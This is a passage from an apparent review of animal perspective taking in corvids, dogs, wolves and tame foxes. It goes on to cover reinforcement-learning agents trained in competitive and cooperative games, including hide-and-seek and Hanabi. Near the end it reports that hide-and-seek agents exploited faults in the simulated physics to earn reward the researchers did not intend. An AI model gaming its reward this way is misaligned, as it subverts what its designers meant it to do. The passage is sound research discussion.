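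A memory-based egocentric strategy might also explain why dogs passed this test and failed the tunnel test. In the carrot experiment, the dogs could tell which plate to avoid from their own earlier view of the experimenter. In the tunnel experiment, they had looked through the screens from her side of the room, so they knew what could be seen from there but had not learned to associate one of the treats with seeing her. To choose well, they would have had to work out that she could now see what they had seen from that side. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differed in other ways, including how clearly the dogs could see the barriers.

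The raven result is harder to explain by an egocentric strategy, but not impossible. A raven that looked through the peephole during a test would have seen an empty room, so a rule about visible competitors can't explain its caution. But it had seen a person through the hole during training, so it might have become careful whenever it heard somebody behind an opening where it had seen somebody before. Such a raven wouldn't need to know which part of its own room was visible from the other side, and the ravens showed no reliable sign that they knew this.

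The ravens changed two behaviours in response to a new cue, as expected if they have the intervening variable Whiten describes. But the hole might have reminded them of the open windows, through which they had also seen others. They already hurried and left caches alone when a competitor was behind an open window, so a single association between the hole and the windows could have produced both changes. Heyes describes this kind of indirect learning in her example of Arthur the chimpanzee.

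A one-way screen could separate the two explanations for both species. The animal would first look through the screen from the observer's side and find that it could see the food. Later, from the food's side, the screen would look solid, and the animal would never have seen anyone through it. A second screen, in a different colour, would look just as solid but be opaque from both sides. If the animal protected its food when it heard an observer behind the one-way screen, but not when it heard one behind the opaque screen, a memory of having seen somebody from that spot could not explain the difference.

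## Competition, cooperation and convergent evolution

Ravens, dogs and chimpanzees all seem to take some account of what others can see. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for more than 300 million years, so researchers often attribute the resemblance to convergent evolution, in which lineages independently develop similar traits that their common ancestor lacked. If that is right, these animals may have faced similar problems, and comparing the species could show which problems favour such abilities.

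### What a claim of convergence requires

To show convergence, researchers need evidence that two lineages have similar abilities and that each evolved its ability separately rather than inheriting it from their common ancestor. Researchers can't test the ancestor, so they look at its other living descendants. If most of those have the ability, the ancestor probably had it too.

The simplest responses to being watched don't meet this standard. Iguanas and hognose snakes react to a person's gaze, and tortoises look up when another tortoise does, so birds and mammals may have inherited such responses from a common ancestor. Following gaze around a barrier is a better candidate for convergence, because nobody has reported it in fish or reptiles. But Miller and colleagues suggest that it is ancestral in birds, since even palaeognaths, the group that includes emus and rheas, do it. In that case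 it might still have evolved separately in birds and mammals, but it would be much older than corvids, so their need to protect caches could not have produced it.

The best candidate for convergence between corvids and apes is therefore a more demanding ability, such as acting on what a rival saw earlier. The evidence comes from only a few species, and researchers still disagree about what it shows.

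Similar behaviour in two animals may have different causes. Van der Vaart's team wrote a computer program that moved its food much as scrub-jays do, but the program kept no record of an onlooker. Corvids and apes could likewise have evolved similar ways to deal with onlookers even if only one of them, or neither, represents seeing.

Shared mistakes may be better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared successes. Young corvids, parrots and primates go through similar stages as they learn to find hidden objects. They also tend to make the same error, searching where they found an object before even though they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. Dogs don't make this error, but they don't reliably reach the last stage, in which an animal works out where an object went without seeing its final move.

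But the error may have a more ordinary cause. In an experiment described by Miller and colleagues, all 14 New Caledonian crows made the error at first. Crows that then practised following food in a human hand improved, while crows that practised self-control did not. The test may therefore partly measure how well an animal follows human hands.

### Two claims of convergence

Emery and Clayton (2004) argued in *The Mentality of Crows* that corvids and apes separately evolved similar mental tools (causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and the ability to think about the future) because they faced similar social and ecological problems. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009) revisited this claim as an open question in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*. They noted that intelligence also seems to have evolved independently in several other groups, including dolphins, hyenas and the dog family. They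 found that many explanations for the intelligence of great apes also fit corvids, which is consistent with convergence but makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

The other claim compares dogs with humans. *Human-like social skills in dogs?* (Hare and Tomasello, 2005) argues that dogs read human social behaviour unusually well, even better than chimpanzees, and that part of this skill is heritable. It proposes that the skill first evolved during domestication, through selection on the systems that control fear and aggression towards people. Hare and Tomasello's reply to critics, *The emotional reactivity hypothesis and cognitive evolution*, suggests that new social skills may often evolve as by-products of this kind of selection. An animal that isn't afraid of people can use its existing abilities with them.

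They suggested that something similar may have happened in human evolution. According to a summary of Hare's argument in the Association for Psychological Science's *Man's Best Friend Lends Insight into Human Evolution*, chimpanzees struggle to cooperate partly because they fear dominant animals and are aggressive towards subordinate ones. On this view, our ancestors became calmer around each other before they became better at working together.

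### Four hypotheses

There are four main explanations for why corvids and dogs respond to being watched, and each makes different predictions:

| Hypothesis | Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cache theft | Animals that hid food in view of others lost it | Species that depend on stored food protect it from onlookers, whether or not they live in groups |
| Social complexity | Animals had to deal with many companions and changing relationships | More social species adjust to onlookers more flexibly, whether or not they store food |
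| Domestication | People favoured animals that were calm or cooperative around them | Dogs do better than wolves raised in the same way, even when very young |
| Learning within a lifetime | Each animal finds out what happens when others watch | Animals of the same species differ according to their experience |

These hypotheses are useful only where their predictions differ, and more than one of them could be true. For example, evolution might make an animal pay attention to others, and the animal might then learn what their behaviour means.

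### Pinyon jays and Clark's nutcrackers

Pinyon jays and Clark's nutcrackers are a good pair for comparing cache theft with social complexity. Both store large numbers of pine seeds. According to Cook and Darr (2025), a single pinyon jay can hide about 2,600 seeds in one autumn, and many pinyon jays spend their whole lives in the flock they were born into. Nutcrackers, by contrast, live mainly in pairs with that year's young.

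Spatial memory seems to be linked to food storing rather than social life. *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* compares four corvid species from the same part of Arizona and reports that nutcrackers and pinyon jays, which depend most on stored seeds, have the most accurate memory for their caches. These two species have very different social lives, so social complexity can't easily explain why they share this ability.

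Vernouillet and colleagues tested whether cache protection follows social life instead. They first reported the experiment in *Highly social pinyon jays, but not less social Clark's nutcrackers, modify their food-storing behaviour when observed by a heterospecific* (Vernouillet, Clary and Kelly, 2021). A heterospecific is an animal of another species. The researchers reasoned that a bird with flexible cache protection should also use it against a thief of an unfamiliar kind. They tested ten birds of each species:

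1. The bird had 45 minutes to eat or hide 50 pine nuts. One tray was next to a transparent divider and the other was on the far side of the cage.
2. Behind the divider there was a bird of the same species, a bird of the other species, a water bottle or nothing.
3. The researchers moved the nearer tray to the other side of the divider for three minutes, in view of the bird that had filled it. They made sure that a third to a half of its seeds disappeared, except when the compartment was empty.
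4. An hour later, the bird got both trays back and could move its seeds while alone.

The pinyon jays hid about 15 or 16 seeds whatever was behind the divider. But the longer another bird stayed close to the divider, the more seeds they put in the far tray, regardless of that bird's species. According to the fitted model, a jay would put about 7.5 seeds in each tray if the other bird never came close. If the other bird spent 20 minutes near the divider, the jay would put about 4 in the near tray and 12 in the far one.

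The nutcrackers hid fewer seeds when another nutcracker was there, averaging 16.2 compared with 22.0 when alone (p = 0.005). They hid an average of 20.3 when a pinyon jay was there, which was not reliably different from when they were alone (p = 0.741). They had lost the same share of seeds to both kinds of onlooker.

This looks like good evidence for social complexity, but there are other explanations. The researchers kept the pinyon jays in a room with scrub-jays and the nutcrackers only with other nutcrackers, so the pinyon jays had much more recent experience of another species. The pinyon jay onlookers also spent less time near the divider than the nutcracker onlookers, so they may have seemed less threatening. The researchers analysed the two species separately, so they did not directly test whether the species differed.

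The published version, *Social information used to elicit cache protection differs between pinyon jays and Clark's nutcrackers* (2023), makes a more modest claim. It reports that both species moved their seeds in response to an onlooker's behaviour, but pinyon jays responded to how long the onlooker stayed near the caches, and nutcrackers to how long it spent stealing from them. Vernouillet and colleagues suggest that pinyon jays, which live in flocks, can rarely hide food in private and so save their precautions for onlookers that come close, whereas nutcrackers can usually wait until they are alone.

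That explanation seems reasonable, but it concerns which tactic suits each way of life, not which species understands more. Ravens also don't fit a simple version of the social hypothesis. Vernouillet and colleagues class adult ravens and Eurasian jays as less social, yet ravens provide the strongest evidence that any corvid takes account of an onlooker it cannot see. However, young ravens live in groups, and nobody has given pinyon jays the peephole test.

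### Food storing outside the crow family

If theft favours cache protection, other birds that store food should protect it too. Tits and chickadees (Paridae) are small songbirds, and some species store far more than most corvids. The review *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) reports that willow tits may store 50,000 items or more a year. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in spatial memory, is about twice as large relative to body weight in the most specialised storers as in species that don't store food.

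Mountain chickadees seem to protect their food specifically from likely thieves. They preferred to hide it out of view of red-breasted nuthatches, which steal caches, but did not seem to mind being watched by dark-eyed juncos, which pose no such threat. This supports the theft hypothesis by suggesting that another family of food-storing birds also protects its caches. It doesn't show that chickadees represent what a nuthatch sees, since they may simply have learned or inherited a wariness of nuthatches.

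Great tits don't store food, yet they remember where other birds hide theirs better than marsh tits, which do. This fits the hypothesis less well if the hypothesis also claims that storing food makes animals better at remembering others' caches. Brodin proposes a trade-off, in which some species specialise in remembering their own caches and others in solving problems and learning by observation. Corvids may be less constrained by this trade-off because they are larger, and small birds have less energy to spare for brain tissue in winter.

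### Dog puppies and wolf pups

The domestication hypothesis predicts that dogs will do better than wolves even when people raise both the same way. This seems to be true for pointing. In a 2003 experiment by Ádám Miklósi and colleagues, hand-raised wolves were worse than dogs at using a pointing gesture to find food. By five weeks of age, dog puppies also look at people more than wolf pups do. Huber and Lonardo cite two experiments from 2021 as further evidence that dogs have social abilities wolves lack.

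If dogs learn to follow human gestures by living with people, very young puppies should be bad at it. *The early ontogeny of human-dog communication* (Riedel, Schumann and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 64 puppies aged 6, 8, 16 or 24 weeks. An experimenter hid food under one of two cups. She then pointed at the correct cup once, pointed at it several times, or put a wooden marker on it. In a control condition, she looked down and gave no cue.

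| Age | One point | Repeated pointing | Marker | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 74% | 78% | 85% | 52% |
| 24 weeks | 84% | 86% | 100% | 48% |

The six-week-old puppies did much better than the 50% expected by chance, and their choices did not improve during the session. They were still living with their mothers and had had little contact with people. Only the improvement with the marker was statistically significant, so Riedel and colleagues conclude that dogs don't acquire these skills mainly through experience.

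That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The 24-week-old puppies scored about 8 to 10 percentage points higher with pointing than the six-week-olds, and 16 puppies of each age are too few to rule out a real improvement of that size. The 16 youngest puppies also came from only four litters, so their results were not fully independent. But learning would have to be very fast to explain how well the six-week-olds did.

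Many puppies went to the experimenter's hand before choosing, which could have led them to the right cup without understanding the gesture. Riedel and colleagues therefore put the cups next to the puppy in two further experiments, and six-week-olds could still use the gestures.

However, most of the evidence that domestication changed dogs is about following gestures such as pointing, which is a different skill from knowing whether a person can see. The difference between dogs and wolves is less clear for attention, since Udell and colleagues found that grey wolves also respond to human attention under some conditions. This rules out a strict version of the hypothesis, in which only domestication makes animals notice human attention. Domestication could still have made the response stronger or more reliable.

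If breeding for cooperation improved these skills, herding and retrieving dogs should also be better at them than dogs bred to work independently. Riedel and colleagues found no reliable difference in how well 26 herding and 18 hunting puppies used human gestures (p = 0.130). In Heberlein's test with forbidden treats, only the independent breeds preferred the treat the owner couldn't see. Cooperative breeds may be more reluctant to steal, but neither result matches the prediction.

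### The tame foxes

Unlike comparisons between dogs and wolves, an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in 1959 could show which traits people selected in dogs thousands of years ago. He and his colleagues bred silver foxes in Siberia, choosing as parents the animals that were least fearful and aggressive towards people. After some generations, many of the foxes sought out human company.

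Hare and colleagues tested young foxes from a line bred for tameness. The foxes used human gestures to find hidden food about as well as dog puppies did, and better than foxes from a line not bred for tameness. The breeders had not selected the tame foxes for following gestures, so this is the most direct evidence that social skills can appear as a by-product of selection against fear.

But the tame foxes may not have gained any new understanding. Selection may only have removed the fear that kept foxes from using an ability they already had, since a frightened fox watches the person and looks for a way out instead of attending to where the person is pointing. Hare and Tomasello's hypothesis allows for this, but the comparison with humans is weaker if the foxes evolved calmness around people and not a skill. The test also measured the use of human gestures, so it doesn't show whether tame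 foxes care if a person sees them.

### Did dogs inherit their skills from wolves?

Range and Virányi, who tested how wolves follow gaze, argue that dogs inherited most of their cooperative skills from wolves. Wolves hunt together, raise pups together and defend a shared territory, so they need to watch their packmates closely and tolerate having them nearby. On this account, dogs only had to accept people as partners during domestication and didn't need new social skills.

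This predicts that wolves that are used to people should do about as well as dogs in many tasks, and at least as well when the partner is of their own species. The gaze-following results fit this prediction. Wolves in packs followed human gaze more often than dogs in packs did, and followed their packmates' gaze about as often as the dogs did. There is also no sign that dogs are better than wolves at following gaze around barriers.

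The inheritance argument explains pointing less well, since dogs follow it better than hand-raised wolves do. Both sides may be partly right, because dogs could have inherited from wolves the ability to follow another animal's attention, and domestication could have made them more interested in human faces and hands. Riedel and colleagues mention a related suggestion from 1980 that dogs are simply easier to train than wolves.

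A small inherited difference could become much larger through learning. A puppy that looks at people a little more often than a wolf pup has more chances to find out what their gestures lead to. By the time researchers test them as adults, the dog may know far more about people, even if the two started with almost the same abilities. Raising dogs and wolves in the same house would not prevent this, because they would not get the same experience.

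### The effects of experience

The learning hypothesis predicts most clearly that animals of the same species will behave differently if their experience differs. Emery and Clayton found this in scrub-jays. Jays that had stolen food re-cached far more after being watched than jays that hadn't stolen. Evolution alone can't explain that difference, because all the groups belonged to the same species. But we still need more than learning to explain why stealing from others should make a jay protect its own food.

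Young corvids also seem to change how they protect their caches as they gain experience. Miller and colleagues report that young ravens' experience in the months after they leave the nest affects where they cache relative to an onlooker and whether they defend or recover their food. Field observations of ravens and Florida scrub-jays also suggest that experience affects where the birds cache. However, young birds mature as they gain experience, so observations can't show exactly what they learned.

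Experience makes it difficult to compare species, as Brodin found with a test of self-control. Food lies in a transparent tube, and a bird has to go round to the open end instead of pecking at the wall. Ravens succeeded every time, but they had previously played with cut-open plastic bottles. Brodin's team gave some tits small plastic tubes for three days before the test:

| Species | No experience with tubes | Three days with tubes |
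|---|---|---|
| Great tit | 68% | 80% |
| Blue tit | 52% | 56% |

The difference between the two species was not statistically significant in the birds without experience (p = 0.141), but it was in the birds that had three days of experience with a toy (p = 0.003).

Most of the experiments on being watched used animals with extensive experience of people. The ravens in the peephole experiment had grown up with people and been taught what a peephole was for. The pinyon jays and nutcrackers had grown up in the wild and then spent seven to ten years in captivity. Hand-raised animals are calmer during tests, but they also have years to learn about human behaviour. Their success shows that members of the species can acquire an ability, but not that they would acquire it in the wild.

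### Why "corvids compete, dogs cooperate" is too simple

Researchers usually test corvids in competition over food and dogs in cooperation with people, but corvids also cooperate a great deal. Male pinyon jays bring food to their mates on the nest, and male Eurasian jays take account of what their mates have recently eaten. Rooks can work together by pulling on opposite ends of a string to bring food within reach. These examples weaken the case that sensitivity to onlookers came from competition in corvids and from cooperation in dogs.

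Clark's nutcrackers usually hide less food when another nutcracker is watching, but they don't always cache competitively. In *Clark's Nutcrackers (Nucifraga columbiana) Flexibly Adapt Caching Behavior to a Cooperative Context*, Clary and Kelly (2016) put 14 nutcrackers in pairs. Each bird hid pine nuts in view of its partner, and the next day it got its partner's tray instead of its own. The birds kept hiding food through all 12 trials, whereas an automatic response to losing what they hid should have made them hide less and less. When the experimenters secretly added nuts to the trays to make each bird's partner seem more generous, the males hid more than they had at the start (p = 0.026), but the females did not.

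Clary and Kelly suggest that the birds adapted to the cooperative nature of the task. This is possible, but the experiment had no comparison group that lost its caches and got nothing in return. Each bird filled a tray and could see its partner emptying it, since both recovered food at the same time. But each also got food from a tray, and may have kept hiding nuts simply because trays in the laboratory always turned out to contain some. The experiment does show that losing caches to a familiar partner doesn't always stop nutcrackers from hiding food.

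Dogs compete with people in many of the tests that supposedly show their cooperative skills. A dog that waits for its owner to leave before taking a sausage is working against her, and so were the dogs that chose a silent container over a noisy one when a person looked away. Breeding for cooperation doesn't obviously explain why dogs would be good at this.

The type of test can also change what an animal seems capable of. Miller and colleagues note that chimpanzees find hidden food more easily when the experimenter competes for it than when she tries to help. In the wild, a chimpanzee has little reason to expect another to point out food instead of eating it. If researchers had tested chimpanzees only with helpful experimenters, they would have underestimated the animals. They may be underestimating corvids in the same way, and perhaps overestimating dogs.

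A fairer comparison would give each species both competitive and cooperative tasks. A raven might watch a partner that shares food and a rival that steals it, with the same barriers in both cases. Dogs could compete with other dogs as well as with people. If competition produced an ability that works only in competition, animals should fail when the same information would help them to cooperate. If they succeed in both, it will be harder to identify which pressure produced the ability, but the evidence that it is general will be stronger.

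### What a comparison across many species would need

Corvids and dogs differ in many ways besides whether they compete or cooperate. Corvids store food, fly, and have very different brains from dogs. Dogs have lived with people for at least 15,000 years, and researchers usually test them with human onlookers rather than other dogs. Any of these could explain a difference in behaviour. When the two behave alike, the cause could be anything they share, including a lot of contact with experimenters.

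Two lineages are too few to identify what caused an ability to evolve. Suppose researchers consider 20 possible causes, each present in half of all lineages and none with any real effect. If they compare *n* lineages, the chance that a given cause is present in every lineage with the ability and absent from every lineage without it is (1/2)ⁿ. With two lineages the chance is 1/4, so about five of the 20 causes would match by accident. With ten lineages it is 1/1,024, so probably none would.

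Comparisons need more than ten lineages, because a cause rarely has the same effect in every lineage and tests sometimes give the wrong answer. The lineages also have to be independent. Ten species of crow may share an ability because they inherited it from one ancestor, which would make them evidence of one evolutionary change, not ten. Researchers therefore need to use a family tree of the species to count how often the ability and its supposed cause appeared together.

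The most useful species to compare would be close relatives that differ in the feature of interest. A test of cache theft would compare corvids that store a lot of food with corvids that store little, with both social and less social species in each group. The theft hypothesis predicts a difference between heavy and light storers at every level of social life, while the social hypothesis predicts a difference between social and less social species even among those that hardly store food. Light storers would need a test that doesn't involve caching, such as competing for food that a person has hidden.

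To test the effects of domestication, researchers could compare several domestic species with their wild relatives, because with dogs alone they can't separate those effects from traits already particular to wolves. The animals would also need similar upbringings, equal practice with the equipment, and onlookers that behave the same way.

Existing research falls far short of this. Miller and colleagues reviewed 20 years of work on how corvid cognition develops and found studies of only 16 of the 139 corvid species. 45% of the papers were about common ravens. Half of the studies had 12 animals or fewer, and few tested whether a species' social life or ecology affected its development.

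Large comparisons are possible when the task is simple. In 2014 Evan MacLean and many colleagues published results from 36 species of birds and mammals on two tests of self-control, one of which was the transparent tube. Among the primates, species with more varied diets did better, but species that lived in larger groups did not, which is evidence against social complexity as the main cause of self-control. Tests of whether an animal knows what another can see would be much harder to run on this scale, because each species would need a suitable onlooker, a reason to care about it, and several control conditions.

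## Artificial agents trained to compete or cooperate

Researchers can change an artificial agent's reward while keeping everything else the same, and then examine what the agent has learned, which they can't do when comparing species. *After 150 years of watching* recommends building such agents and comparing them with animals, partly because nobody knows what kind of experience is enough to produce perspective taking.

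### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. At each step it receives some information about its surroundings and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward, which can be negative. The training program then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. One round of the game is called an episode.

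When several agents share an environment, the reward for an action also depends on what the others do. If the others are learning too, a strategy that works now may stop working later. But the reward is not defined in terms of what another agent sees or thinks, so training favours tracking another agent's view only if this earns more reward than the alternatives the network happens to find.

Training resembles learning within a lifetime, since one network changes in response to its own rewards. However, the network usually starts with random weights and may need far more experience than any animal gets, which makes training more like evolution in this respect. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and one later strategy appeared only after 380 million episodes. A pinyon jay that hides 2,600 seeds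 each autumn would need about 146,000 years to hide that many. Researchers usually stop adjusting the weights before a test, so the agent can adapt during the test only if its network has some form of memory.

Baker and colleagues compare competitive training with an evolutionary arms race, in which each side's improvement puts new pressure on the other. The comparison is useful but limited. Their agents shared a single set of weights, so there was no population of varied individuals for selection to act on.

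Animals also start with tendencies that these agents lack. Aru and Vicente (2018) point out in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* that newborns already prefer to look at faces, which helps them learn about people. An agent that starts with random weights has to learn from reward alone that the direction another agent is facing matters. So if a training pressure produces a behaviour, that pressure was enough for that network, but corvids and dogs may have come to the same behaviour in another way.

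### When tracking another's view pays

A made-up example shows when an agent benefits from knowing what a rival can see. A weak agent finds food, and a stronger rival can see the food half the time. If the agent takes food that the rival can't see, it gets a reward of 1. If it tries to take food that the rival can see, the rival attacks and the agent gets a reward of −2.

**Illustration: competition**

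| Strategy | Rival can't see the food | Rival sees the food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try | 1 | -2 | -0.5 |
| Never try | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try only when the rival can't see | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the cooperative version, the agent has a partner that can see the food half the time. The partner goes to the food on its own when it sees it, and otherwise needs a signal from the agent. Signaling reduces the agent's reward by 0.5. If the partner reaches the food, the agent receives 1 as its share.

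**Illustration: cooperation**

| Strategy | Partner can't see the food | Partner sees the food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always signal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never signal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Signal only when the partner can't see | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

In both games, the best strategy depends on whether the other agent can see the food. Competition rewards the agent for keeping the food secret, and cooperation rewards it for revealing the food. If the agent could also move objects, it would benefit from blocking a rival's view or clearing a partner's.

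An agent that is still learning will often misjudge what the other can see. If it is right with probability *q*, whether or not the other sees the food, its average earnings are:

```
Competition:   0.5 × q × 1   +  0.5 × (1 - q) × (-2)         =  1.5q - 1
Cooperation:   0.5 × q × 0.5 +  0.5 × (1 - 0.5 × (1 - q))    =  0.5q + 0.25
```

In the competitive game, the agent has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to do better than never trying. At 60% it loses 0.1 on average, so it might learn to avoid all food before it learns to judge what its rival has seen. In the cooperative game, any accuracy better than guessing is enough. This difference comes from the penalties chosen here, not from competition itself. If the penalty for trying for food its rival has seen were only 1, the same would be true in the competitive game.

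### An artificial subordinate

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) describes a game much like the competitive example. The researchers modelled it on an experiment from 2000 in which a subordinate chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one couldn't see some of it. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* (Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, 2002) reports eight experiments, which replicated that basic result but also tested other explanations.

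The artificial subordinate moved around a grid 11 or 13 squares wide. A dominant agent and one piece of food appeared at random in a five-by-five area. The dominant did not learn, and only its position and the direction it faced mattered. It could see everything in the half of the grid in front of it. The subordinate gained 1,000 points for eating food the dominant couldn't see, lost 1,000 for eating food the dominant could see, and lost 0.1 for each step.

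The subordinate's network received maps of where the food and the agents were, as far as it could see them, along with the dominant's orientation. The maps passed through a layer that picks out local patterns, and the result went through two layers of 32 units each. A memory layer of 128 units, called an LSTM, then let the agent keep track of things it had seen earlier in the episode. The output was a value, *Q*, for each possible action:

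```
Q(action) = V + (A(action) - highest A of any action)
```

*V* is an estimate of how good the situation is, and *A* is an estimate of how good each action is compared with the others. If *V* is 900, and *A* is 5 for moving forward and 2 for turning left, moving forward is worth 900 and turning left is worth 897. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. During training it also made random moves, less and less often over most of the 20 million steps.

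Labash and colleagues compared egocentric vision, which moves and turns with the agent, with allocentric vision, a fixed map seen from above. They also compared egocentric actions, such as moving "forward", with allocentric ones, such as moving "north". Only the agents with egocentric vision and egocentric actions learned the task well. When tested from every possible starting position, they ate the food in 93.4% of the episodes in which the dominant couldn't see it, and left it alone in 99.3% of those in which the dominant could. Agents with the worst combination of vision and actions ate only 32.6% of the food that was safe to eat.

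The other agents scored low, but they may still have been able to tell what the dominant saw. A similar network was trained only to classify whether the dominant could see the food, without moving. With the fixed map, it was over 90% accurate after four passes through the training examples, but with the egocentric view it reached only about 83% after 20. The moving agents therefore seem to have had trouble turning the information into a route. Animals, including the dogs that watched three cups, may fail tests of whether they understand what others see for similar reasons.

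The researchers also examined the trained networks with a linear probe, a simple calculation used to predict one fact from the activity in a layer. In three of the four kinds of agent, the probe reliably predicted whether the dominant saw the food. Only one kind did well at the task, so at least two kinds carried the information without making good use of it.

### A rule about directions

These results don't show that the agent represented seeing. Since nothing ever blocked the dominant's view, a simple rule about directions would have been almost enough:

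```
Dominant faces     Leave the food if it lies
north              north of the dominant
east               east of the dominant
south              south of the dominant
west               west of the dominant
```

The only missing cases are those where the food is exactly level with the dominant. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to their own experiment. They call such rules shortcuts, meaning ways for a network to score well without using the process the researchers had in mind. They don't claim that the agents used this shortcut, only that the results can't rule it out.

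The rule can fairly be called a shortcut even though, in a world without obstacles, it gives the right answer about what the dominant can see. The logical problem applies here too, because training does not favour the idea of seeing over a rule that earns the same reward.

The probe doesn't settle the matter either. In this game, eating the food carries a 1,000-point penalty exactly when the dominant sees it. A network that represented only "this food is bad" would therefore give the probe the same information as one that represented "the dominant sees this food". To tell the two apart, researchers would need situations where being seen doesn't matter, such as when the onlooker is friendly, and others where food is harmful for another reason.

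Labash and colleagues claim only "level 0" perspective taking for their agents, because the agents needed thousands of episodes of practice on the same task, whereas the chimpanzees had no training on theirs. The final test also used the same kinds of starting positions as the training, so the agents never had to cope with anything new.

In *Standoff*, Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of ability with new situations. In their game, the player watches two treats of different sizes go into two of five boxes, sometimes followed by swaps. An opponent watches too, but a wall may block its view at any stage, so it can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. The opponent heads for the best treat it knows of and gets there first, so the player should choose the best treat that the opponent won't take.

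The researchers trained a network with a memory by showing it the correct box for each example, rather than by using rewards. When the training covered every combination of beliefs, accuracy was at least 97%. Networks trained without an opponent did badly when an opponent's presence changed the right answer, which is unsurprising because they had no chance to learn what an opponent does. But Michelson and colleagues report that the network also generalised poorly from other narrow sets of situations, so its high accuracy after broad training may reflect many separate rules.

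### Hide-and-seek

In Labash's game, the agent only had to judge another agent's view of food. Hide-and-seek rewards an agent for keeping itself out of view, which is closer to a jay choosing where to cache. In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a hider that saw its surroundings as a camera would. A seeker that followed fixed rules chased it around a square arena with obstacles. The hider received a reward of 0.001 for each step it survived and a penalty of 1 when the seeker caught it.

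The team trained seven versions, changing the hider's speed, the seeker's behaviour, the layout or the reward. Two versions received an extra reward of 0.001 for each step out of the seeker's sight and lost the same amount for each step in view. The researchers then used a linear probe to predict from each trained network whether the seeker could see the hider. For comparison, they also applied the probe to untrained networks.

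| Hider | Average survival, out of 1,000 steps | Probe accuracy, trained | Probe accuracy, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 526 | 78% | 60% |
| Basic | 500 | 75% | 64% |
| Faster, rewarded for staying unseen | 406 | 63% | 60% |
| Random seeker and layout | 291 | 95% | 71% |
| Random seeker | 277 | 95% | 65% |
| Rewarded for staying unseen | 236 | 95% | 66% |
| Slower | 73 | 81% | 69% |

The hiders that survived longest had some of the lowest probe scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fast hider can run away when the seeker gets close, whereas a hider with a moderate disadvantage has to keep track of whether it is visible, and one with too great a disadvantage learns little of use. This explanation is plausible, but they trained only one network for each of the seven versions, so another training run could have changed the order.

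The fast hider with the extra reward is the most puzzling. It often followed the seeker from behind, watching it while staying out of its view, but the probe did hardly better on this hider's network than on an untrained one. If a raven behaved this way, we would probably conclude that it knew what the seeker could see. The hider's network may have held this information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the hider may have learned to stay behind the seeker without working out its view.

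A high probe score could also come from an egocentric strategy. When a hider sees the front of a nearby seeker, the seeker can usually see the hider too, so the network may have registered only the seeker's appearance. The probe scores combine all kinds of scene, but a score for only the scenes where the hider sees the seeker and the seeker can't see the hider would be more informative.

Baker's team made the game more complex by training both sides and giving them objects to move. One to three hiders faced one to three seekers among walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' scoring was the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Each agent's network received the positions and movements of whatever was in view. It processed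 them with attention layers, which can relate any number of objects to each other, and used an LSTM for memory.

The agents went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. About 10 million episodes later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
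5. By 380 million episodes, seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter.
6. Hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

The reward depended only on lines of sight, and the hiders learned to prepare hiding places before the seekers could look for them. But a hider doesn't need to represent the seekers' view to build a shelter. A hider closed in on all sides can't see any seekers either, so it could aim for surroundings in which it sees none. Baker and colleagues did not probe the networks for information about what the seekers could see. They tested whether the training helped with five other tasks, such as counting boxes that had moved behind a wall or returning to a starting point. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the comparison agents on three of these tasks, but none of the five involved what another agent could see.

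The agents also exploited faults in the simulated physics, including the one that let seekers ride boxes. The researchers hadn't intended this, but it earned reward. The agents could just as easily have learned an unintended way of staying hidden.

Hide-and-seek was partly cooperative, because teammates shared the reward. Hiders often carried separate boxes to the same building site, and teams of three locked 36% more boxes in the preparation phase than a single hider did. We therefore can't tell from this experiment what competition would have produced without cooperation.

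### Games in which agents help each other

The usual test of cooperation is the card game Hanabi. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a way to study reasoning about others' beliefs and intentions. Players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in the right order. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give each other a limited number of hints, and the team shares a score of up to 25.

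Hints are limited in the card game Hanabi, so, as in the cooperative illustration, a hint is worth giving only if it tells the partner something useful that the partner doesn't know. In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) trained agents that reasoned, to a limited depth, about what other players believed. The agents got extra reward for sharing useful private knowledge with teammates.

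Hanabi agents never have to work out what a partner can see, because the rules let each player see every hand but its own. A partner's knowledge of its own cards does change as it receives hints. Hanabi is therefore more like a knower-guesser test than a line-of-sight test, and an agent could play it well without being able to tell that a wall blocks somebody's view.

Agents can also learn shortcuts in Hanabi. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains that agents trained with the same partners can reach superhuman scores by developing private conventions. For example, the hint "blue" might come to mean "play your first card", whatever colour that card is. An unfamiliar partner doesn't know the convention, so the agent plays poorly with them. Testing agents with new partners, which researchers call zero-shot coordination, shows how much of a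 score depends on these conventions.

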